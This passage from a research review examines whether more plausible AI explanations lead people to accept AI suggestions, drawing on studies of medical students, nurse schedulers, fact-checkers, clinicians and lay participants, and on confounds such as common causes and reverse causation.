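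The researchers gave all the explanations a similar length and format. The misleading ones often used accurate premises to support a wrong conclusion. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the main results:

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the one the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |
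| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Misleading explanations cut the odds of a right answer to about 0.36 times the odds in the group without explanations. The two-point gain from correct explanations was not significant.

The second row of the table can be used to estimate how often students accepted the misleading suggestions. Students with misleading explanations chose the promoted answer on about 64% of questions (70% of the 91% they got wrong), compared with about 20% for students without explanations, a difference of 44 percentage points. Since students would otherwise have chosen a different answer in roughly 80% of cases, the estimated acceptance rate is 44 / 80, or about 55%. The same calculation for correct explanations gives 2 / 79, or about 3%.

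The difference between 55% and 3% is strange. Students who follow a wrong argument more than half the time should also follow a right one fairly often, especially when they know as little as these students did. Guessing among the five options would give 20% right answers. One possible reason for the difference is that the correct explanations described the relevant medicine without pointing clearly to an option. Another is that the researchers deliberately wrote the misleading explanations to persuade and the correct ones only to inform.

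Teng and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations harm novices more than correct ones help them. The percentages support this for the materials they used. Starting accuracy does not explain the difference, though it might for the physicians diagnosing skin conditions. The students started at 21% accuracy, which left far more room to rise than to fall, yet their accuracy fell by 12 points with misleading explanations and rose by only 2 with correct ones. But the correct explanations barely changed anyone's answer, so it would be premature to generalise from this result.

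Students who saw explanations were about half a point more confident than those who did not, and whether the explanations were correct made almost no difference. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than their wrong ones, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had been misled.

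The trial varied whether explanations were correct, and the researchers intended even the misleading ones to be plausible. An editorial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes the aim as simulating exposure to plausible-sounding errors. Solan mentions ratings of students' confidence in their answers, but none of how convincing they found the explanations. The similar confidence in the two groups is only weak evidence that both sorts of explanation were about equally convincing, because any explanation may make a guess feel more secure.

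A breakdown by question comes closest to comparing plausibility levels. On questions where the misleading explanations were "highly persuasive", 82% of students who read them chose the promoted answer, compared with 18% of those without explanations. Where the explanations were less persuasive, the figures were 42% and 23%. The same method as before gives acceptance rates of about 78% for the more persuasive explanations and 25% for the others.

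This would be strong evidence that acceptance rises with plausibility if separate judges had rated the explanations before the trial. If the researchers called an explanation persuasive because many students followed it, the difference exists by definition. The questions also differed in content, but it seems unlikely that the promoted answers were simply more tempting on the "highly persuasive" questions, since students without explanations chose them slightly less often there.

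When an experiment compares correct with misleading explanations, the answer that the AI supports also changes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with this problem, in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six fictional cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than those who received error-free advice. The trial is good evidence that bad advice does harm, but it cannot show how much of the harm depended on the explanation.

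### Arguments for and against everyday answers

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, discussed earlier, people gave correct answers lower ratings after reading an argument in favour of them. Palta and colleagues also tested arguments against each answer, and the arguments for and against together. The table shows the average change in ratings on the five-point scale, compared with ratings made without an argument. The first number in each cell is for questions about social situations and the second is for questions about general common sense.

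| Argument shown | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

The arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, shifting ratings by more than a point. People were rating answers to questions that required no expertise, such as where someone without a car might listen to the radio in private. A fluent paragraph from GPT-4o still made many of them doubt an answer that others had considered likely.

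The supporting arguments had weaker and less consistent effects. For social situations, the overall change in the distribution of ratings was not quite significant (p = 0.069). An answer's average rating stayed the same in about half of cases, rose in 28% and fell in 22%.

Seventeen language models rated the same answers and arguments. On average, supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of correct answers by 0.25 to 0.42 points but lowered people's ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that a person who reads that an obvious answer is plausible may conclude that it is *only* plausible.

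The labels on the rating scale may have encouraged this. A 3 meant "plausible", a 4 "likely" and a 5 "very likely". Without an argument, correct answers had average ratings of 4.1 and 4.35, and incorrect ones 2.3 and 2.4. Someone who read an argument that an answer was plausible, and took that conclusion literally, would rate the answer 3. This would lower the ratings of correct answers and raise those of incorrect ones, and both changes occurred. The fall may therefore be due more to the arguments' conclusions than to how well the arguments supported them.

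People rated the answers rather than the arguments, so the ratings measure acceptance, as belief in the answers, and not how plausible the arguments seemed. An argument may have failed to raise a rating because it was poor or because the reader already agreed with it.

The researchers checked beforehand that the arguments were reasonably believable. For each of 40 answers, four people compared arguments by four language models and chose the one that explained the answer best and was most believable. They picked GPT-4o's most often, though they found the choice difficult because the arguments were so similar. The main study used only GPT-4o's arguments, so it had one level of explanation plausibility, along with a condition without arguments and conditions in which the argument opposed the answer. Adding clearly worse arguments for the same answers would have given it a second level.

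### What two levels can establish

Suppose an experiment compared valid and invalid explanations of the same headline, and people similar to the participants rated the valid ones more plausible. If significantly fewer participants accepted the AI's verdict when given the valid explanations, the relation between plausibility and acceptance would not be monotone.

The opposite result would confirm much less, since a two-level experiment can miss a fall in acceptance elsewhere on the plausibility scale. Broad categories such as "valid" and "invalid" can also hide a fall within a category. For example, five explanations, ordered from least to most plausible, might have acceptance rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 45% and 40%. If the first two are invalid and the other three valid, average acceptance is 20% for invalid explanations and 45% for valid ones. These averages seem to strongly support a monotone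 relation, even though acceptance falls twice among the valid explanations.

If the relation between plausibility and acceptance is monotone, acceptance at any level of plausibility between two tested levels must lie between the two observed rates. If those rates are equal, acceptance must be constant between them. On true headlines, for example, belief was almost the same with valid and invalid explanations, so either plausibility made almost no difference over that range or validity did not change plausibility much. This reasoning assumes monotonicity, so it cannot test it.

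Interpreting these experiments depends on knowing which explanations people found more plausible, as the medical students' results show. The students accepted about 55% of misleading suggestions and 3% of correct ones. If they found the misleading explanations more plausible, the trial strongly supports the idea that acceptance rises with plausibility. If they found the correct ones more plausible, acceptance fell steeply as plausibility rose, unless the correct explanations left it unclear which answer they supported. If they found both equally plausible, something other than plausibility produced the gap of more than 50 points. A few plausibility ratings from similar students would distinguish these cases.

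## Ratings compared with decisions in nurse scheduling and fact-checking

People's ratings of how plausible an explanation is help predict whether they will accept an AI suggestion only if the ratings match their decisions. Studies of nurse scheduling and fact-checking collected both, and the ratings often changed when the decisions did not.

### Advice on a hospital shift plan

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with 16 staff at a German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who draw up shift plans, and four were registered nurses.

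The prototype forecasts patients' care needs and staff absences over the next 30 days, then suggests changes to the plan, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an overstaffed early shift. A rule-based program picks changes that reduce a penalty score for staffing gaps and broken rules. The explanation is very short but faithful, because it names the part of the penalty that the change reduces most, for example "reduction of overstaffing".

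Each participant used five versions of the interface. Three showed only forecasts. The other two each gave six suggestions, with explanations in one version and without them in the other, and the order of these two versions varied between participants. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses while accepting or declining each suggestion, and filled in questionnaires after each version.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
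|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, 1 to 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

The participants together accepted 71 of 96 suggestions without explanations and 72 with them. Neither acceptance nor confidence changed significantly, but both shifts in attention were significant. In interviews, 11 participants called the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Three had not noticed the explanations.

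Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reassured people and partly replaced their own checking of the plan. Average viewing time on the advice area of the screen rose from 28 to 42 seconds, but that area included the explanations, so there was also more to read. Eye-tracking cannot show whether a reader found the reasons convincing.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect on acceptance, conventionally defined for this design as half the standard deviation of the individual changes. A study of 16 people would miss an effect of that size slightly more than half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 34 people. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between the numbers of suggestions a person accepted in the two versions, the smallest change this study had an 80% chance of detecting was probably between 0.8 and 1.2 suggestions out of six, or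 13 to 20 percentage points. Among the lay people who judged skin photographs, text explanations added only about 5 or 6 points to the effect of the AI's prediction.

### What the trust questionnaire measured

Trust in the nurse-scheduling system correlated strongly with how explainable people found it (r = .71). Participants rated both in questionnaires at the same sitting, so the correlation may arise because people who liked the system rated it highly on everything, rather than because good explanations increased their trust.

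The explainability score was 5.25 without explanations and 5.28 with them, so the scale probably measures a general impression of the system. Trust also barely changed (5.35 and 5.32).

The correlation also seems to pool all 80 questionnaires, five from each of the 16 people. The paper marks correlations as small as .27 as significant, and they could not be with only 16 observations. Forty-eight of the 80 questionnaires were about the forecast versions, which had no suggestions to accept.

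### Explanations and evidence in fact-checking

In a larger experiment, reported in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. Four of the verdicts were wrong. Participants saw each verdict with the AI's certainty as a percentage, and to check it they could click to read the two documents it was based on. They had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

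The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- **Verdict explanation:** reasons for the verdict, with references to the documents.
- **Uncertainty explanation:** passages that agreed or conflicted, and how they affected the AI's certainty.
- **No explanation:** a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty.

| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
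|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction | 54.2% | 57.8% | 51.8% |
| Usefulness for the decision, 1 to 7 | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |
| Helpfulness for judging the AI's reliability, 1 to 5 | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |

Participants found both kinds of explanation significantly more helpful than the repeated verdict, but did not use the AI's predictions significantly more often (p = .164). The published test statistic implies a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference between any two groups, so verdict explanations could have raised use of the predictions by almost 10 points or lowered it slightly.

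The documents may have weakened the influence of the explanations, because people who have read the documents can judge a verdict for themselves, however good or poor its explanation is. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%.

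*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of recommendations, found a similar gap between ratings and decisions. It compared four ways of organising an explanation. The share of participants who gave the top rating for comprehension ranged from 33% to 63%, a highly significant difference. The version rated highest for comprehension had the lowest acceptance, 39% compared with 41% to 46% for the others, though the differences in acceptance were well within chance. Understanding an explanation differs from finding it plausible, and people may understand why a system recommended something they don't want.

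### Conflicting results on trust and agreement

After the last claim, Warren and colleagues measured participants' trust in the fact-checking system. Participants who trusted the system more said they used the explanations more (r = .26) and the documents less (r = −.29). The paper reports that agreement with the AI correlated positively with trust across all participants (r = .425) but negatively in every group: −.35 with uncertainty explanations, −.17 with verdict explanations (not significant) and −.35 with no explanation.

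Trust could in principle be linked to more use of explanations and less agreement, since people who trust a system might read its explanations closely, notice the flaws and decide to do more research. It is much harder to explain how trust could be linked to more agreement overall but less agreement in each group.

The scoring of the trust scale does not explain this. Participants rated ten statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers reversed the scores for the two negatively worded ones, so a higher total means more trust. The p-values and standard errors fit 208 people overall and about 70 in each group, so all of these correlations compare people rather than decisions, and a difference in the unit of analysis does not explain this either.

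*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes how an association in a population can reverse within its subgroups. This could happen here if one group had much more trust and much higher agreement than another, but the three groups were similar in both. Average trust was 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 out of 50. To produce these correlations, differences between the groups would have to account for more than half of the variance in both trust and agreement, but they account for less than 2% of either. If the three group correlations were right, the overall correlation would have to be about −.3.

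At least one of the reported results must therefore be wrong. The most likely mistake is in the group figures, because their average, −.29, equals the overall correlation between trust and use of the documents. The paper may report those correlations in the wrong place. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes a later version of the paper that calls the trust scale "subjective reliance" but repeats the conflicting figures. Until someone reanalyses the data, the negative correlations are not good evidence that people who trust an AI more agree with it less.

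### How far a bare verdict moves people

Ratings of explanations can also predict decisions poorly because many people follow an AI that gives no reasons. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. In the study, 300 people in the United States rated ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct). They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong for half the statements, and could change their rating.

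One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw a deliberately implausible explanation, which was vague, supported a different conclusion, or discussed a different subject, such as cats when the statement was about humans. A third group saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT. The table gives averages over the ten statements, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Verdict only | Implausible explanation | Plausible explanation |
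|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the AI's verdict | 57.5% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Changed sides on the statement | 24.3% | 24.9% | 35.2% |

The second row comes closer to measuring acceptance, because it counts people who switched sides of the scale or went from no opinion to an opinion. On both measures, an implausible explanation did about as well as no explanation, and a plausible one did about 10 points better.

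This is one of the better tests of plausibility so far. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, used the same statements in every group and recorded people's initial opinions. The explanations also seem to have differed in plausibility as intended. In their comments, 29% of the people given implausible explanations complained of mismatched answers, while only one person given plausible explanations found an explanation slightly off.

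On nine of the ten statements, the plausible explanation moved more people towards the verdict than the implausible one did. On the tenth, the share who moved was 61% with the implausible explanation and 49% with the plausible one. With about 100 people per group, a difference that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten, so one reversal in ten statements is not surprising. However, the experiment tested only two levels of plausibility, so it could have missed a fall in that share elsewhere on the scale.

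When most people already follow a verdict given without an explanation, the plausibility of an explanation can predict less about acceptance. If 57.5% of people follow the verdict alone, an explanation can raise acceptance by at most 42.5 percentage points. In the nurse-scheduling study, where staff accepted 74% of suggestions without explanations, the limit was 26 points. The real limit is lower because some people refuse for reasons that an explanation cannot change, such as knowing that a colleague has asked for that day off.

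The correlation between plausibility and movement can therefore be tiny even when plausibility makes a difference. The implausible and plausible groups differ by 9 points, but the correlation is only about 0.1. Most people would have done the same with either explanation, so knowing which one a person saw would hardly help to predict whether that person moved.

Sergeeva and colleagues also emphasise that 42% of the implausible group criticised the quality of the advice, yet between 41% and 79% of that group moved towards the verdict, depending on the statement. This suggests that people followed advice they thought was bad. But they do not report how often the critics themselves moved, and on an average statement the critics and the people who moved could barely overlap.

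### Trust in a system and ratings of one explanation

Most of the ratings discussed here describe a whole system rather than an individual explanation. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

In the health study, trust in the system correlated only weakly with how much people changed their opinions. The raw correlations are positive for some statements and negative for others because, when the AI called a statement false, following it meant giving a lower rating, which counted as a negative change. After correcting for direction, 29 of the 30 correlations are positive. The correlations average 0.30 with the verdict only, 0.27 with implausible explanations and 0.16 with plausible ones.

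Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people judge a plausible explanation on its merits, but rely on the system's reputation when its reasons are missing or poor. If so, trust in the system matters most when there is no good explanation. The idea is sensible, but with about 100 people per group, the lower average for plausible explanations could be due to chance.

Trust predicts decisions better when researchers ask about it repeatedly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave each person 30 problems and asked after each one how much they trusted the AI, from 0 to 10. Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients. The AI showed its answer and its confidence but no explanation. People who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer more often when they had reported higher trust after the previous problem (the correlations between trust and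 switch rate were 0.80 to 0.95).

These correlations are so high partly because they use the average switch rate at each level of trust instead of individual decisions. If the switch rate rose steadily from 20% at a trust of 0 to 60% at 10, with the same number of decisions at each level, trust would have a correlation of 1 with the average switch rates but only about 0.26 with individual decisions. The averages also combine different people, so they do not show that someone switches more often as their own trust grows. And because the ratings were of trust in the AI generally, even a perfect correlation would not show how people respond to a more plausible explanation.

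### Differences within people and between people

Ratings of single explanations can still mislead if an analysis confuses differences between people with changes within one person. The table shows invented figures for three shift planners who rate every explanation from 0 to 10. Each planner's cases are split into a less plausible half and a more plausible half, based on that planner's own ratings.

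| Planner | Less plausible half: rating | Accepted | More plausible half: rating | Accepted | Average rating | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the job | 2 | 70% | 4 | 90% | 3 | 80% |
| Some experience | 4 | 45% | 6 | 65% | 5 | 55% |
| Very experienced | 6 | 20% | 8 | 40% | 7 | 30% |

Each planner accepts suggestions 20 percentage points more often when the explanation is more plausible. But planners who give explanations higher plausibility ratings on average accept fewer suggestions. This could happen if experienced planners easily understand the explanations but seldom need the advice, while new planners find the explanations puzzling but follow the advice because they have little else to rely on.

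Pooling the ratings from all planners would give acceptance rates of 70% at a rating of 2, 67.5% at 4, 42.5% at 6 and 40% at 8. Acceptance would seem to fall as ratings rise, although it rises with the rating for every planner. Pooling can also cause the opposite mistake, as when an analysis combines neurosurgeons in training with fully qualified ones.

*Repeated Measures Correlation* describes a statistic that avoids both mistakes by using only the variation within people. It equals +1 for the three planners, while an ordinary correlation of the six pairs of numbers is −0.54. The paper also plots datasets with the same overall trend but opposite trends within individuals. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* warns that some findings from comparisons between people may not describe any individual's experience.

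In the nurse-scheduling study, when suggestions came without explanations, participants who were more confident in their decisions tended to accept fewer of them (a rank correlation of −.67). More confident participants may simply have known more about scheduling, so the correlation does not show that making a planner more confident would lead that planner to accept less advice.

The fact-checking data would allow a better test, because participants rated the usefulness of the explanation for every claim. Sun reports that when participants did not use the documents, they used the AI's prediction more often (64% vs. 50%) and found the explanation more useful (5.36 vs. 4.73). The thesis swaps the two usefulness ratings, but its description of the result and the overall average of 4.93 both fit the order given here. In a statistical model, the gap in usefulness shrinks from 0.63 to 0.36 points,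 probably because some of it came from differences between participants.

Ratings and decisions therefore seem to change together from claim to claim, though they did not across types of explanation. Participants also used wrong verdicts half as often as right ones (36% against 73%) and rated their explanations as less useful (4.56 against 5.30). But participants gave these ratings along with their decisions, and people can find an explanation useful because it exposes a mistake, as the X-ray readers' ratings of bad heatmaps showed. Neither version of the study reports how individual participants' ratings relate to their own decisions.

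## Whether plausibility causes acceptance

Even if people accept suggestions more often when they rate the explanation highly, the explanation may not be the reason. In Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues' (2022) *Painting the black box white*, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with help from a simulated AI. Participants who rated its written explanations higher also changed their diagnoses more often after seeing its output (a rank correlation of .57).

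At least three causal accounts could produce this correlation:

- **Persuasion:** a plausible explanation gives people reasons to believe the suggestion, so they accept it.
- **Common cause:** something else, such as an easy case or an opinion the person already held, makes the explanation seem plausible and also leads the person to the AI's answer.
- **Reverse causation:** people accept the suggestion first and then rate its explanation more kindly.

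The electrocardiogram study is consistent with all three possibilities. The explanations may have persuaded the readers. Residents and specialists also rated the explanations differently, and residents ended the study with more trust in AI, so experience could have affected both the ratings and acceptance. Finally, the readers rated each explanation at about the time they settled on a final diagnosis, so the decision could have influenced the rating.

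### Persuasion

Koehler's (1991) review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, concludes that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that to explain a claim, people have to assume for a moment that it is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence, and meanwhile they neglect the alternatives. A doctor who reads why an AI suspects pneumonia has to look at the X-ray as if the patient had pneumonia. If the explanation is plausible, a hazy patch starts to look like an infection, and the doctor may give less thought to other causes.

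Ready-made explanations have a similar effect. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) gave 130 people five claims, including one that quarantines ended the Black Death. A randomly chosen half of the people also read an explanation of each claim. Average confidence in the claims was 59% without explanations and 70% with them.

In a later experiment, explanations also raised the speaker's average reliability rating from 45 to 58 out of 100. They added about 11 points to confidence when the speaker was a non-expert and 5 when the speaker was an expert. A good explanation may therefore persuade people partly by making its source seem competent. The same may be true of AI. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an image-classification study in which people underestimated the system's accuracy after seeing implausible explanations.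 If implausible explanations make an AI seem less competent, an absurd heatmap could also make a doctor less willing to accept its next suggestion.

An explanation can also resolve a disagreement by supplying missing information. In Chen, Liao and colleagues' (2023) *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 26 people thought aloud while using an AI's predictions. One participant saw that the AI had labelled the subject of a biography a professor but had highlighted medical terms. The participant realised that the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction.

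Most experiments on persuasion by AI explanations vary whether people get an explanation, or how much of one, rather than how plausible it is:

- In Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues' (2022) *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, 28 healthcare workers estimated patients' risk of a heart attack. They gave the AI's advice more weight when it came with an explanation.
- Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 people judge the political leaning of news articles. The odds of changing an answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones.
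- In Mishra, Holstein and colleagues' (2026) *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices. Explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

People may also be persuaded by reasons that have no value as evidence. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the AI's separate assessments of a car from its photographs and from its specifications. Participants followed the AI more when they could see that the two assessments matched, even though the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments matched.

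*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) comes closer to isolating plausibility. Participants saw a person's age and education and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI made a prediction and highlighted one of the two features as its reason. The main analysis covers 70 participants who believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more.

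When the AI predicted a high income for someone in their twenties with a master's degree, it highlighted either the degree or the person's youth. These participants would find the degree a sensible reason and youth a strange one. For predictions like this, which fitted their beliefs, they agreed with the AI 90.7% of the time when the reason was sensible and 83.6% of the time when it was strange (p = 0.017). Because the predictions were the same, the 7-point difference is good evidence that plausibility affects agreement. The randomized experiment on health statements found a similar effect of about 10 points, and Nourani and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with videos.

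The published figures allow another comparison, which the paper does not make. The AI predicted a low income for some of the young graduates. To someone with these beliefs, youth is a sensible reason for that prediction and a master's degree is a strange one. Agreement with these predictions was 25.0% with the sensible reason and 22.1% with the strange one, a difference of 4 answers out of 140. The true effect could still be 10 points or so, but there is no clear sign that the better explanation won over people who were inclined to disagree, who are the only people it could switch to agreement.

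### Common cause

Easy cases can produce both plausible explanations and agreement with the AI, as they probably did in the glioma study. In the following invented example, doctors agree with the AI in 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, whatever the heatmap looks like.

| | Plausible heatmap: cases | Agreed | Implausible heatmap: cases | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80 | 76 (95%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
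| Hard cases | 30 | 21 (70%) | 70 | 49 (70%) |
| All cases | 110 | 97 (88%) | 90 | 68 (76%) |

Plausibility has no effect on agreement. Over all 200 cases, agreement is about 13 points higher with plausible heatmaps, but only because 73% of them belong to easy cases, where agreement is higher, compared with 22% of the implausible ones.

Comparing easy cases with easy cases and hard with hard removes the gap only if the researchers classify the cases correctly. If they misclassify one case in five, a gap of about 9 points remains. This is a serious problem for the glioma reanalysis, which estimated difficulty from the doctors' accuracy.

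A common cause can also hide a violation of monotonicity. Suppose making a heatmap more plausible lowered doctors' agreement by 5 points in both easy and hard cases. Overall agreement would still be higher with plausible heatmaps (83%) than with implausible ones (76%), so the data would seem to support a monotone relation.

The doctor's existing opinion can also cause both plausibility and acceptance. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A doctor who has already diagnosed pneumonia will probably find the AI's reasons for pneumonia convincing, but would probably keep the diagnosis without them. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) shows that this bias can affect research results. When the researchers controlled for people's prior beliefs, their conclusions about which explanation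 methods worked best changed.

People who agree with the AI may not read its explanation. Some of the participants who thought aloud for Chen and colleagues decided quickly when the AI confirmed a strong intuition, without checking its reasons. When the AI contradicted a strong intuition, participants tended to discount its output. One participant, who knew something about truck drivers' pay, said they would ignore the prediction. Participants with weak intuitions studied the explanations more closely and tended to defer to the AI if they found nothing wrong. People are therefore probably easiest to persuade when they are unsure. These participants were mostly highly educated and experienced with machine learning, so others may read explanations differently.

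*EUCA* (2021), an interview study, found the same habit. One interviewee would "not even waste my time" checking the explanation of an expected prediction.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, showed them an AI's prediction, and then asked for a final answer. Participants took about half as long over the final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. To test attention, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. All of them had already chosen the same answer as the AI.

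When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 43% of the time. The odds of switching were about six times as high with text explanations as with none, and five times as high with bar charts. But the researchers tested text and bar charts in a later round with a different AI, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

The income experiment suggests how strongly prior opinion can influence acceptance. Participants agreed with the AI 91% of the time when both its prediction and its reason fitted their beliefs, but only 22% to 25% of the time when the prediction did not. Anyone who compared these groups without considering the predictions would see a gap of 66 to 69 points between better and worse explanations. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* warns against treating such gaps as effects of the explanation, because people who ignored the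 explanations would produce them too. Changing only the explanation changed agreement by at most 7 points, far less than the raw gap. The researchers designed the predictions to conflict sharply with people's beliefs, so prior opinion may matter less in medicine.

### Reverse causation

People also adjust their view of the evidence to fit their decision. In Holyoak and Simon's (1999) *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, college students rated arguments in isolation, read a difficult legal case involving those arguments, reached a verdict, and then rated the arguments again. Their ratings moved towards the side they had chosen. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports a similar shift in further experiments with a legal case. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their assessment of the facts changed with it.

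A doctor who accepts the AI's diagnosis may similarly come to think that its heatmap was rather good. This could create a monotone curve where plausibility has no effect at all. Suppose doctors see 300 heatmaps and would initially rate 100 of them 4 out of 10, 100 of them 5 and 100 of them 6. They accept half the suggestions at each level. If they rate the heatmaps only after deciding, and each acceptance adds a point while each rejection subtracts one, the results look like this:

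| Rating after the decision | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

The curve goes from 0% to 100% without ever falling, yet a better heatmap would not have changed any decision. The same problem may affect the neurosurgeons' study, because the neurosurgeons gave their ratings together with their final grades.

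Asking for the rating first would help but might not solve the problem. According to *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, people's view of the evidence shifts towards their emerging decision, so the shift can begin before they announce an answer. The shift can also combine with persuasion. For example, a heatmap might make a doctor lean slightly towards pneumonia. That would make the heatmap look better, which would make pneumonia seem even more likely. The legal experiments did not involve AI, so we cannot infer from them how large the shift would be for a heatmap.

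### Whether the average holds for each person

Acceptance could rise with plausibility on average in a properly randomized experiment even if some people reacted in the opposite way. In Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues' (2025) *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with both the estimates and explanations. The explanations matched parts of each image with similar parts of the model's training images.

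The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates and to 14.3 when explanations were added, though the second improvement was not significant. Average agreement with the model rose only from 70% to 73% with explanations, but one clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Six clinicians became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days.

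Acceptance may still have risen with plausibility for both the clinician whose agreement fell to 69% and the one whose agreement doubled, if only the second found the explanations plausible. The first said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its predictions. The second said they had improved his or her trust and understanding. To test this, the researchers would have needed plausibility ratings for individual explanations. Explanations also always came last, so practice or a change of approach between sessions could account for some of the differences.

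In the study of student dropout, among people who saw text explanations and were initially right, those with no AI experience switched to a wrong AI prediction 73% of the time, compared with 37% for those with some experience. *The Drawback of Insight* (2024) found that people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotion, agreed with an AI more when it gave no explanation than when it gave one, even an empty one. Others showed no such difference. These results concern whether an explanation is given and who reads it, so they also don't show what happens when an explanation becomes more plausible.

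*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a different feature of AI advice, in which the average hid opposite reactions. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. The AI withheld its advice on two of the middle decisions for a randomly chosen group and always gave advice to the rest. The researchers then counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

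| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 |

Weighting the two differences by group size gives an average effect of almost zero. Someone who analysed only the whole sample could therefore have concluded that abstention made no difference. The difference between the groups' reactions is statistically significant, though the fall among people with lower self-rated expertise is not significant on its own.

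Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the pattern to mental effort. People who consider themselves experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, so less advice makes them more receptive. For a similar reason, a more plausible explanation that is also longer or more technical could conceivably reassure a novice but annoy a specialist who has to check every step. The experiment did not vary plausibility, so it is only a reason to look for such differences.

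### An experiment that could separate the accounts

To separate persuasion from the other two accounts, researchers would have to control which explanation the doctor sees and record the doctor's opinion beforehand. An experiment with chest X-rays could work as follows.

1. The researchers choose X-rays on which doctors often disagree with the AI, including some where it is wrong. For each suggestion they prepare four explanations of similar length and format, from absurd to very convincing.
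2. Other doctors with similar training rate the explanations. Each of them sees only one explanation per X-ray, and the researchers keep the sets whose ratings clearly differ.
3. Each participant diagnoses an X-ray alone and states how confident he or she is.
4. A computer randomly selects one of the four explanations and shows it together with the AI's suggestion. For a few X-rays it shows nothing, and the participant simply looks again.
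5. The participant gives a final diagnosis, then says whether he or she adopted the AI's answer because the AI suggested it.

Showing the suggestion and explanation together avoids a weakness of the glioma study, where the doctors had usually chosen a grade before the heatmap appeared. The second look without AI shows how often doctors change their minds unprompted. It also helps check step 5, since people don't always know why they changed an answer.

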